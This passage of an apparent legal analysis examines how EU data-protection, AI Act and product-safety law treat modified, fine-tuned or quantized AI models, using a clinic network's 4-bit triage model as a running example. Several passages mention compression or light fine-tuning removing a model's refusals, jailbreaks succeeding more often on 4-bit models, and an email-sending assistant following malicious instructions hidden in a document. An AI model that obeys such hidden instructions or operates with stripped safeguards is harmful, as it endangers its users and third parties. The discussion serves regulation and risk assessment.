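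For a downloadable model, reasonable steps would probably include:

- withdrawing the old file and putting a notice on the download page;
- asking the hosting site to alert account holders who downloaded it;
- telling known customers and anyone who publishes popular compressed versions.

The notice should ask people to delete the old version and any copies they made from it. It should not name the person, since that would spread the information further.

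None of this guarantees that every copy will disappear. The ICO lists irreversibility and the removal of safeguards by others among the problems of publishing a model's weights openly. A clinic network that never returns to the download page may keep using the old weights for years. Anyone who modifies a model should therefore record where they got it and check regularly for corrections, especially if they handle sensitive data or supply the model to others.

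### Orders, fines and compensation

Data protection authorities can fine a controller, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase data. The EDPB says they can order a controller to erase the unlawfully processed part of a training set or, where that is not possible, the whole set or even the model. Authorities can order erasure even if no one has requested it. They must choose a proportionate measure, considering the risk to people, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. In September 2026, the EDPB adopted guidelines on how fines relate to these other powers.

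Because orders must be proportionate, an authority may treat the network and the developer differently. The network can replace its 4-bit copy within days, so an order to delete it would cause little hardship. Ordering the developer to destroy a model that took months to train is much more drastic, and the authority might accept retraining or tested unlearning instead. An order against the developer alone would not remove the network's copy, so the authority may have to act against both. National law can go further. In Italy, nobody may use data that an organization processed in breach of data-protection rules.

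The person can also claim compensation for damage, including distress, caused by an infringement. The Court of Justice has held that there must be damage as well as an infringement, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

The network could hardly excuse itself by saying that the data came from someone else's model, because it chose to compress that model and give it to staff. Evidence of careful checks would help its case, but relying on the developer's full-precision test would count against it. The developer would have to explain why it published weights from which ordinary compression could recover the data.

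When several controllers are involved in the same processing and share responsibility for the damage, the person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. This rule may not apply here, because the developer published the original weights and the network ran an altered copy, which a court could treat as separate operations. The person might then have to prove an infringement by each organization and show how each contributed to the damage.

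### The joint guidelines have not appeared

The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which could clarify a modifier's position under both laws. The timetable has slipped repeatedly. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* that regulators expected to issue the guidelines in early 2026. In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor promised them for later that year.

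*EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an EU official said in March 2026 that the guidelines would not wait for pending changes to the legislation and that a consultation draft would follow in the coming months. The week the European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, the IAPP's *A view from Brussels* still forecast a first draft soon and described a final version as possible by the end of the year. No draft appears to have been published by early December 2026.

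## When does altering a general-purpose model make someone its provider?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose AI model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The main indicator is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Fine-tuning typically uses thousands of times less computation than that threshold, and quantization millions of times less, regardless of how they affect the model's safety.

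### The gap in the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, but not people who only use them, to document the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. According to Recital 97, these models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". Whoever develops a new model and places it on the market is its provider, but no article of the Act defines how much change makes a model new.

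Article 25 turns some modifiers into providers, but it covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Recital 109 says that when someone modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model, the provider's duties are limited to the modification. Hacker and Holweg see two ways to read this. The recital may concern only original developers that update their own models, in which case other modifiers have no duties for the model. Or it may mean that anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model.

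They prefer the second reading because the original developer often does not know about the change, so giving it the duties would achieve little. Recital 109 also refers to duties along the value chain, and there is no chain if only one company is involved. They also give the example of a hypothetical organization that takes one of the most powerful models, fine-tunes it on hate speech from the forum 4chan and produces a hateful chatbot. On the first reading, nobody would have to assess the new model's risks.

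These are good reasons to want the second reading to be right. But a recital can help interpret a law and cannot impose duties by itself, so the question stays open until the Court of Justice rules.

### The Commission's test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) adopt a narrow form of the second reading. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality is the range of tasks the model can do, and capabilities are what it can do and how well. Systemic risk is a legal term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities behind such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

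A "significant" change is hard to measure, so the Commission offers an indicative criterion, which is met if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute (the number of operations used to train it).

The test applies only when someone other than the original developer or a party acting on its behalf changes the model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the first large training run, such as quantization or distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that publishes a 4-bit version of its own model therefore has the same duties for that version as for the original. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it is less clear who is changing it. The Commission decides this case by case and regards control over the weights as an important factor, so a hospital that only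 uploads training examples may not count as the modifier.

The model must also be a general-purpose one, which the Commission generally assumes if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The modifier must then place its version on the market. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if the process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The clinic network's triage would probably count even if the network never gave the model to another clinic.

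### Working out the threshold

For large language models, the Commission accepts a rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per training token. If the developer in the clinic example trained its 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 7.2 × 10²³ operations, enough by a wide margin to make the model general-purpose. One third of that total is 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

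Suppose the clinic network fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of clinical notes, about as much text as 1,000 books. This takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 50,000 times too little to make the network the model's provider. Training on the notes three times would triple the number of operations, because every pass counts.

Quantizing a model by plain rounding takes a few operations per weight, or tens of billions in total. More careful methods also run a sample of text through the model, which adds about two operations per weight per token, or around 4 × 10¹⁵ for 260,000 tokens. Choosing the best rounding adds more, but even ten times as many operations would leave the total millions of times below the threshold.

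| Change to the 8-billion-weight model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Running a quantization sample of 260,000 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁵ | about 1 / 57,000,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 / 50,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 1 / 500 |
| Pruning half the weights, then repairing the model with 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1 / 100 |
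| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1 |

The last row simplifies the rule to a comparison of token counts. If a modifier trains all the weights, the number of weights is the same on both sides and cancels out. The modifier then crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion tokens, or roughly 50 million books. A modifier using LoRA would need even more text, because the computer does not calculate updates for the frozen weights and so performs somewhat fewer operations per token than the rule of thumb gives.

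The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, calculated by multiplying the number of processors by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. With the figures it uses for a common data-center processor (989 trillion operations per second at 50% utilization), one processor would take under three hours to fine-tune the model on the clinical notes and about 15 years to reach the threshold. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers used in training.

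Compression therefore almost never triggers the compute test. A 4-bit copy could answer most of the requests the original refused, or start to reproduce data the developer had removed, and the organization that compressed it would still be far below the threshold.

Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever distills a model has generally made a new one, especially if a different company trained the teacher. They then become the provider of a general-purpose model only if the student is itself general-purpose. A student with 3 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²² operations to train, which is below the 10²³ threshold, and the teacher's training does not count toward the total. The Commission can still treat such a student as a general-purpose model if it is good at a wide range of tasks.

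### When the modifier does not know the original figure

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk;
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations for any other general-purpose model.

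For the clinic network's model, the second figure corresponds to fine-tuning on about 700 billion tokens, which is far less than 5 trillion but still thousands of times more than the network has. The test is normally stricter when the original figure is unknown, because most general-purpose models took more than 10²³ operations to train. A company planning a very large modification would therefore benefit from asking the developer for that figure.

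The guidelines have no rule on whether to add together a company's repeated changes to the same model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. Adding the changes together would fit the rule's purpose better, since otherwise a company could avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into four smaller ones. Even with a running total, the clinic network could retrain its model on new notes every week for centuries without reaching the threshold.

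### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it. Some of these duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source license.

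A modifier that becomes a provider has much more demanding duties if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification, which makes sense because a model's risks depend on all its weights. The modifier can argue that its version no longer has such advanced capabilities, but it must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

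The consultation draft included another route to these duties, which the final guidelines omit from their rules for modifiers. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute brought the combined total, including the original model's, above 10²⁵ operations for the first time. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, taking the total above 10²⁵. The second company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk under the draft, but it is below the final version's indicative threshold because it used less than a third of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg supported the draft rule because it would have stopped companies from splitting up a model's development to avoid the stricter duties, and removing it looks like a mistake.

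### Who answers for the model below the threshold?

The guidelines do not specify who must keep an altered model compliant with the Act when the modifier has not become a provider. Orrick thinks they imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. It recommends that developers require reports from modifiers by contract, because the Act does not oblige modifiers to tell developers anything.

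That reading is hard to apply to downloadable weights, because a developer cannot document a change it doesn't know about. It also fits poorly with the Commission's own description of a model's lifecycle, which covers work by the provider or on its behalf and treats other people's modifications separately. The better view is that the original developer is responsible for the model it released and that, below the threshold, nobody has a provider's duties for the change itself. As Orrick recognizes, the problem with this outcome is that fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks that the official documentation might never mention.

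The modifier's choice of name could also matter. Orrick suggests that a company may become the provider if it markets a modified model under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. In their example, a business called Prompt Company would become a provider if it offered its staff "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it called the same thing "UnicornGPT". The Commission's statement that modifiers become providers "only if" they make a significant change counts against this view. Still, the clinic network could easily avoid the argument by labeling its copy as an altered version of the developer's model.

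Whether the network is the provider of an AI system is a separate question. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that a system can move into a higher risk tier when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. Triage may be such a case, however little computation the network uses.

### Why the Commission chose compute

Training compute is fairly easy to estimate and combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. The Commission expects a modification above the compute threshold to change the model enough to matter to authorities and to companies that build on it, and to involve enough new data to justify the copyright duties. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the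 effect of so large a change.

The threshold is relative because training on a given dataset takes more computation for a larger model. If the threshold were a fixed number, people who modify large models would reach it with much less data than people who modify small ones.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burdens. The concern about burdens is serious, because if everyone who fine-tuned a model became a provider, a small firm that trained a model on its own product manuals would need a copyright policy and a public training summary.

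Few modifications currently meet the criterion, but the Commission expects the number to grow. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that the later stages of training may have accounted for 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. A company that did that much training on somebody else's model would use two thirds as much compute as the original training did, which is twice the threshold.

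### A poor guide to safety

The amount of compute used to modify a model is only weakly related to the effect on its safety, since even a little fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Developers cannot reliably foresee the effects of small modifications, just as the Commission argues they cannot foresee the effects of very large ones.

The criterion is only indicative, so a small modification could in principle still be significant. The FAQ describes the rule more rigidly, as applying "specifically when" a modification exceeds one third, but the guidelines are the better authority. Their wording leaves room for the Commission to act against someone who uses little compute to strip the safeguards from one of the most advanced models, since that could greatly increase the model's systemic risk.

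It is much harder to call the change significant for a model like the clinic network's. A lower refusal rate does not make a model more general, and it is doubtful whether it makes the model more capable, since the original could already have produced the harmful text. It also does not amount to systemic risk in the legal sense, which only the most advanced models can have. The return of one person's medical history does not fit any of the three categories. For smaller models, then, both the Commission's definition of a significant change and the one-third figure exclude safety damage.

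### Adding consequences to compute

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but add a second test, a combination they call "compute and consequence scanning". A modifier first checks whether it has used more than a third of the original compute. Whatever the answer, it then looks systematically at what could go wrong because of the change. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they might occur and how easy they are to notice. If either test is positive, the modifier becomes a provider unless it has extensive evidence that the model's risks have not materially changed.

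Their examples show how the second test would work:

| Modification | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Not a provider |
| Fine-tuning on news reports, after which the model falsely accuses someone of a crime | Provider |
| Changing the weights to disable refusals | Provider |
| Connecting the model to an ordinary company archive | Not a provider |
| Connecting the model to the documents of a nuclear regulator | Provider |

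Fine-tuning on clinical notes resembles the news example, because the data describes real people and mistakes could seriously harm them. The clinic network would probably be a provider under this test unless it could show that the risks had not grown.

Hacker and Holweg do not discuss quantization, but their principle covers any change that significantly affects a model's risks, regardless of how much computing it requires. A scan on paper would not reveal which compressed models are dangerous, because neither the compression method nor the number of bits reliably predicts this. The modifier would have to test the finished file. Hacker and Holweg considered requiring such tests for every fine-tuned model and decided that the burden on smaller organizations would be considerable. For compression, their lighter paper-based scan would either lead to the same testing burden or miss dangerous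 models.

Even so, their approach addresses a weakness in the Commission's rule. A reasonable compromise would be to ask modifiers for a short paired test of refusals whenever they change the weights of a model they supply to others. Changing the weights would not by itself make them providers.

### Measuring the change in behavior

Regulators could also compare how the original and modified models behave. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this option. One method compares the models' capability profiles, and another compares their answers to individual questions. The second can detect changes that an average hides, such as when a compressed model gets as many answers right as the original but makes different mistakes.

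Testing every altered model would be slow and expensive, so the study also considers proxies, such as the fine-tuning method and the amounts of data and compute. It proposes experiments to test how well these predict changes in behavior. The European Commission (2025) says the study is part of a series that informed the guidelines. The Commission adopted a compute proxy with a specific threshold.

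Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately set no threshold of their own. They see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one and regard the choice of threshold as a matter of law and policy. They also considered whether a developer could prepare before release by calculating how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behavior. They know of no technique that can make this calculation and doubt that one will appear soon.

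### Where the model ends and the system begins

Deciding how much a model has changed requires knowing what counts as part of it. Sun and colleagues criticize the Commission's guidelines for not clearly defining "model". They raise the same objection to Hacker and Holweg, whose categories of substantial and insubstantial changes include some changes that arguably do not affect the model.

Sun and colleagues apply their own definition, trained weights plus architecture, to individual components:

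| Component | Part of the model? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| LoRA add-on | Yes, even as a separate file |
| Standing instructions (the "system prompt") | No |
| Documents the system looks up | No |
| Temperature setting | No |
| Filter on inputs or answers | Only in some cases, if training produced it |

Under this definition, connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's documents changes only the system around it, however dangerous the result. Hacker and Holweg accept that most problems with documents a model looks up arise in the system, and would make an exception only for catastrophic risks. Sun and colleagues' boundary is clearer. If the danger comes from the documents, it makes sense to deal with it through the rules for systems, provided those rules cover the use.

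The clinic network also could not avoid the definition by supplying only its LoRA add-on and telling the other clinics to download the original model themselves. Sun and colleagues reject the argument that this would not count as distributing a modified model, because the add-on cannot work without the weights it adjusts.

Quantization changes the trained numbers, so under this definition it changes the model. But Sun and colleagues do not try to determine how large a change must be to make someone a new provider.

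### Choosing changes that escape the rule

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. Hacker and Holweg advise companies to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers.

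Yew and colleagues wrote before the final guidelines, but several of the strategies they describe could help companies evade compute thresholds. A company could distill a powerful model into a smaller one that needs little training of its own. It could also spread the training over many devices, which makes the compute hard to measure. For high-risk systems, they suggest that a company might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, and then argue that it changed very little, even if the effect is the same.

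The one-third rule is so lenient that most modifiers don't need such tactics. The few companies that train on a very large scale have more reason to use them, particularly near the 10²⁵ mark, where the duties increase sharply. Distillation is the most plausible way to avoid those duties, because it can transfer much of a model's ability to another model without the computation that created that ability being counted. Hacker and Holweg would close this gap by presuming that a student model has its teacher's generality and capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise.

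Under a test based on consequences, some modifiers would prefer not to look for new risks, because finding one would make them providers. Hacker and Holweg partly address this by making the risk scan compulsory. For more intensive kinds of fine-tuning, they also treat the modifier as a provider unless its tests show that the risks are stable.

### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information from providers, evaluate their models, and require them to reduce risks or to withdraw a model from the market or recall it. It can also fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build systems on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission's AI Office if they believe the model's provider has broken the rules.

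Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain those models or apply unlearning where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify not doing so. This concession applies only to the AI Act and does not limit anyone's right to erasure under the GDPR.

These powers apply to providers. If the clinic network's 4-bit copy answers dangerous requests that the original refused, the Commission can question the original developer and ask it to act, but a recall would not remove the copy from the network's computers. To use these powers against the network, the Commission would first have to show that the network had significantly changed the model, and the Commission's own guidelines suggest it did not.

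The guidelines are not binding, so a court could decide differently who counts as a provider. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and it alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. For now, someone whose changes fall far below the threshold has little reason to expect enforcement action as a model provider.

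## When do product-safety rules treat an altered AI system as new?

EU product-safety rules generally treat an altered product as new when the change falls outside the original risk assessment and either raises the risk or gives the product a new purpose. For AI, the clearest case is a new purpose. An organization that turns a general-purpose model into an emergency triage tool takes on the main safety duties even if it doesn't change the weights. Quantizing a high-risk system to 4 bits may have the same effect, depending on how it affects the system's accuracy and robustness. The AI Act's rules on such changes start to apply in December 2027, but medical-device law already applies.

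### The Blue Guide's three criteria

A manufacturer assesses a product's risks before selling it. If somebody changes the product later, that assessment may no longer fit. The European Commission explains when the changed product counts as new in its "Blue Guide", a non-binding notice on EU product rules that it last revised in 2022. As CERRE summarizes the test, three things must be true:

1. The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed, and the first risk assessment did not foresee this.
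2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the product available or, under laws that also cover first use, puts it into service.

The 2022 revision of the EU's Blue Guide added a section on software, with a parallel three-part test for software changes. According to Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), the revision also says that the manufacturer of a finished product should foresee the risks of the software inside it, including safety risks from cyberattacks and lost connections. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide the updated EU product rules* explains that software updates usually count as maintenance. Some changes, however, require a new assessment.

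An update that corrects a baby monitor's clock is maintenance, but one that makes the monitor sound an alarm when a baby stops breathing gives it a new purpose and a new hazard, because parents may rely on an alarm that fails. Under the Blue Guide, whoever makes such a change can reuse existing tests and documents for anything the change does not affect.

### The AI Act's version

The AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk systems. Their providers must carry out a conformity assessment, the check before sale or use that a system meets the legal requirements. For high-risk AI, these cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider in three situations:

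| What the third party does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A clinic chain resells a vendor's triage system under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | A retailer adds video analysis to a recruitment tool |
| Changes the purpose of another system, which then becomes high-risk | A company turns a general chat assistant into a recruitment tool |

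In the first situation, the parties can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has reached the market or entered service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Unlike the Blue Guide, this definition does not mention increased risk, so its wording could cover an unplanned change that makes a system safer.

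Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the organization, such as a hospital, keeps the modified system for its own use.

Article 43(4) also contains an exception for systems that continue to learn while in use. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Quantization is a one-off change, so this exception does not fit it well. But a provider can get much the same result under Article 3(23) by planning for a 4-bit version in its first assessment.

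Providers can therefore assess a system narrowly, which is cheaper, or test a wider range of uses and changes so that fewer of them require a new assessment later. CERRE points out that this choice determines who in the supply chain has to reassess the system.

### A recruitment tool and its variants

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor had it assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, which is another high-risk purpose, feeds it new kinds of data such as performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

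CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves their treatment open. The definition suggests the following answers:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies | Probably substantial, because the assessment covered only entry-level retail jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Not substantial if the vendor planned for this; otherwise it depends on whether error rates shift, for example between demographic groups |
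| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | Not substantial if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Probably substantial if accuracy changes significantly and the vendor had not planned for it |

Moving an AI system from one high-risk use on the AI Act's list to another clearly changes its purpose, but CERRE considers it ambiguous whether widening a single listed use does too. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", which suggests that widening a use can also change the purpose. For example, a tool tested only for ranking shop assistants may be poor at ranking accountants.

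In the last row, the vendor changes the model and is already the provider, so it has to do the new assessment. The retailer may not know about the change.

### When one system's update upsets another

In CERRE's second example, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it recommends doses of anesthetic. System C monitors patients after surgery and sets off alarms sooner for those System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

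The vendor of System A retrains it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned this change, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now describes a different group of patients. Systems B and C may receive inputs outside the range in which their vendors tested them, and System C, which nobody has altered, may miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

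Article 3(23) is poorly suited to this case because it applies to one system at a time. None of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification, yet the hospital's combined system carries a different risk. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines cover interconnected systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That helps classify the combination as high-risk but does not settle which party must reassess it after an update.

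The hospital is best placed to test the combination because it connected the systems and can see all of them. It can do so only if vendors announce their updates, and CERRE finds that the Act mostly does not address such notices. A hospital that compresses System A itself could cause the same problem if the compressed model gives slightly higher or lower scores.

### General-purpose systems have no baseline

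Deciding whether a modification is substantial requires comparing the altered system with the one the provider assessed. CERRE points out that this is usually impossible for a general-purpose system such as a chat assistant, because its provider has not carried out a conformity assessment and the system has no specific purpose against which to measure a change.

The third situation in Article 25(1) partly fills the gap because it depends only on the new purpose. CERRE describes a company that connects to a general chat system over the internet, sends it a job description and résumés with a carefully worded prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not technically changed the chat system.

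Gradual changes in use are harder to classify. For example, a company might give all its employees the same assistant, and the human resources staff might start using it to summarize résumés and then to compare candidates. Managers may never have decided to use AI for recruitment. CERRE warns that a low threshold for such changes could turn many ordinary users into providers. It gives a similar example of university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers but grade the students' work themselves. Assistants that plan and act on their own make the problem worse, because they might begin a high-risk task that nobody assigned.

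The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would shift some of this responsibility back to the original provider. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising or examples promoted them.

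This approach would give more systems a baseline, because their providers would have to assess them. A customer that used such a system for recruitment might then remain a deployer, because it would not be turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one. However, the draft applies to systems, and a file of downloadable weights is a model. Whoever builds a high-risk system around the weights is its provider from the beginning, so Article 25 is not needed to make them one.

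### Does a 4-bit copy "affect compliance"?

Suppose a hospital buys a high-risk triage system that its provider assessed at 16 bits per weight, then quantizes it to 4 bits to run it on cheaper computers. The system's purpose stays the same, and the provider had not planned for the change. The hospital becomes the provider only if quantization affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.

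The most relevant provision is Article 15, which requires a system to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout its life. As Choi and colleagues explain, Articles 13 and 15 also require the provider to state in the instructions the level of accuracy users can expect.

There is a good argument that quantization affects compliance. The provider declared the accuracy of the system it tested, and rounding changes nearly all of that system's weights. Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example, which seems less drastic than rounding the model. Quantization may also reduce robustness, since in the jailbreak experiments certain attacks succeeded more often against 4-bit versions of some models.

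An average can also hide a serious change. Suppose the original system misses 5% of urgent cases among both women and men. If the 4-bit copy misses 8% among women and 4% among men, and the two groups are equally large, the overall rate rises only to 6%. Many hospitals might accept that figure without noticing that the rate for women had risen to 8%. CERRE suggests that a significant effect on bias, robustness or interpretability should count as affecting compliance. Its list of model changes that can alter a system's risks includes distillation and unlearning. Quantization isn't on the list, but the same reasoning applies.

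However, Article 3(23) requires that the change affect compliance, and a recital cannot override an article. If the appropriate level of accuracy is 90%, a system that scores 93% before quantization and 92% afterwards complies in both cases. Different processors and software libraries can also produce slightly different outputs from the same weights. If every numerical difference counted, moving a system to a new server would require a new conformity assessment.

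Much of the evidence of damage also concerns chatbots that stop refusing harmful requests. The Act sets no minimum refusal rate, and a triage tool that only produces an urgency score may never receive such a request. CERRE cautions against reading the Act so broadly that providers and deployers avoid improving their systems.

The narrower reading fits the text better, but under it the hospital cannot know whether it has become the provider until it tests the compressed system. A sensible rule would treat unplanned 4-bit quantization as a substantial modification unless a paired test shows that the system stays within its declared accuracy, both overall and for each relevant group of patients. The hospital should also repeat the provider's robustness tests. For 8-bit quantization, where the experiments mostly found small effects, a shorter test should be enough.

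The original provider could spare its customers this uncertainty by testing common 4-bit formats and including them in its first assessment.

### How other product laws treat changes

Other EU product laws use similar tests but exempt different people:

| Law | Change that creates new duties | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Changes the provider planned in its assessment |
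| General Product Safety Regulation | Unforeseen change that affects safety and creates or increases a hazard | Changes by or for private consumers for their own use |
| Medical Device Regulation | New purpose, or a change that may affect compliance | Devices that health institutions make and use themselves, under conditions |
| Machinery Regulation | Unplanned change that increases risk and calls for certain new protective measures | Non-professional users who change a machine for their own use |
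| Cyber Resilience Act | Change that affects cybersecurity compliance, or a new purpose | People who do not supply the changed product to others |

**Consumer products.** Under Article 13 of the General Product Safety Regulation, someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer, at least for the part the change affects. The regulation exempts changes that private consumers make for their own use. A parent who installs a fine-tuned model in a child's talking toy therefore does not become its manufacturer, even if a technician does the work for them. A shop that buys such toys, changes the model and sells them is a manufacturer. Companies and clinics that use a model cannot rely on this exemption.

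**Medical devices.** Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disease or predicting its course in a particular patient. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, someone who changes the purpose of an existing device, or changes the device in a way that "may" affect compliance, becomes its manufacturer. The word "may" is in the regulation's binding text, whereas the AI Act has it only in a recital. A hospital that quantizes a triage device it has bought could therefore become the device's manufacturer before anyone shows that accuracy has fallen.

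Article 5(5) makes an exception for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The institution must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, but it does not need the usual conformity assessment. The main conditions are that it:

- does not transfer the device to another legal entity;
- works under a suitable quality management system;
- documents why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs equally well;
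- publishes a declaration about the device and reviews experience from its clinical use.

The exception does not cover production on an industrial scale. Hospitals also cannot rely on it merely because their own version is cheaper, since the comparison with products on the market is about patients' needs.

An EU expert group has published a flowchart for software changes to older devices, with examples of significant and insignificant changes. CERRE recommends using it as a pattern for the AI Act. The European Union's amending regulation also lets the Commission limit some AI Act duties, including those in Article 25, where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

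The new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has a narrower test than the AI Act. Greater risk counts only if it makes certain protective measures necessary, such as new guards that require changes to the machine's safety controls. For example, a factory might compress the vision model that stops a robot arm when a person approaches, making the model slower to recognize people. If the factory then needs a new light barrier connected to the safety controls, it has probably made a substantial modification. If restoring the original model would solve the problem, that is the better option.

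The amending regulation removed machinery from the direct scope of most AI Act rules, including Articles 25 and 43(4). The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether a company that changes the AI in a machine becomes its manufacturer will therefore depend mainly on machinery law.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity rules for software and connected devices, but not for medical devices under the Medical Device Regulation. Under the Act's recitals (European Union, 2024), software updates, like physical repairs, can count as maintenance if they don't change the product's purpose or affect its compliance. A security fix that only reduces risk is normally not a substantial modification, but an update that adds a new way to enter data may be, because attackers can try to exploit that input.

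Under Article 22, an outsider who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they also make it available on the market. A company that compresses a model for its own office assistant is therefore not covered, but it may be if it sells the assistant. Under the AI Act, by contrast, continued internal use is enough.

The European Commission announced non-binding guidance on substantial modification on 27 July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, with 67 practical examples across all the guidance's topics. According to CERRE, the draft's criteria were whether an update introduces new routes for an attack, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. These criteria would suit compressed models. For example, if a 4-bit assistant can send emails and follows malicious instructions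 hidden in a document more often than the original did, the likelihood of a known attack has increased. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026.

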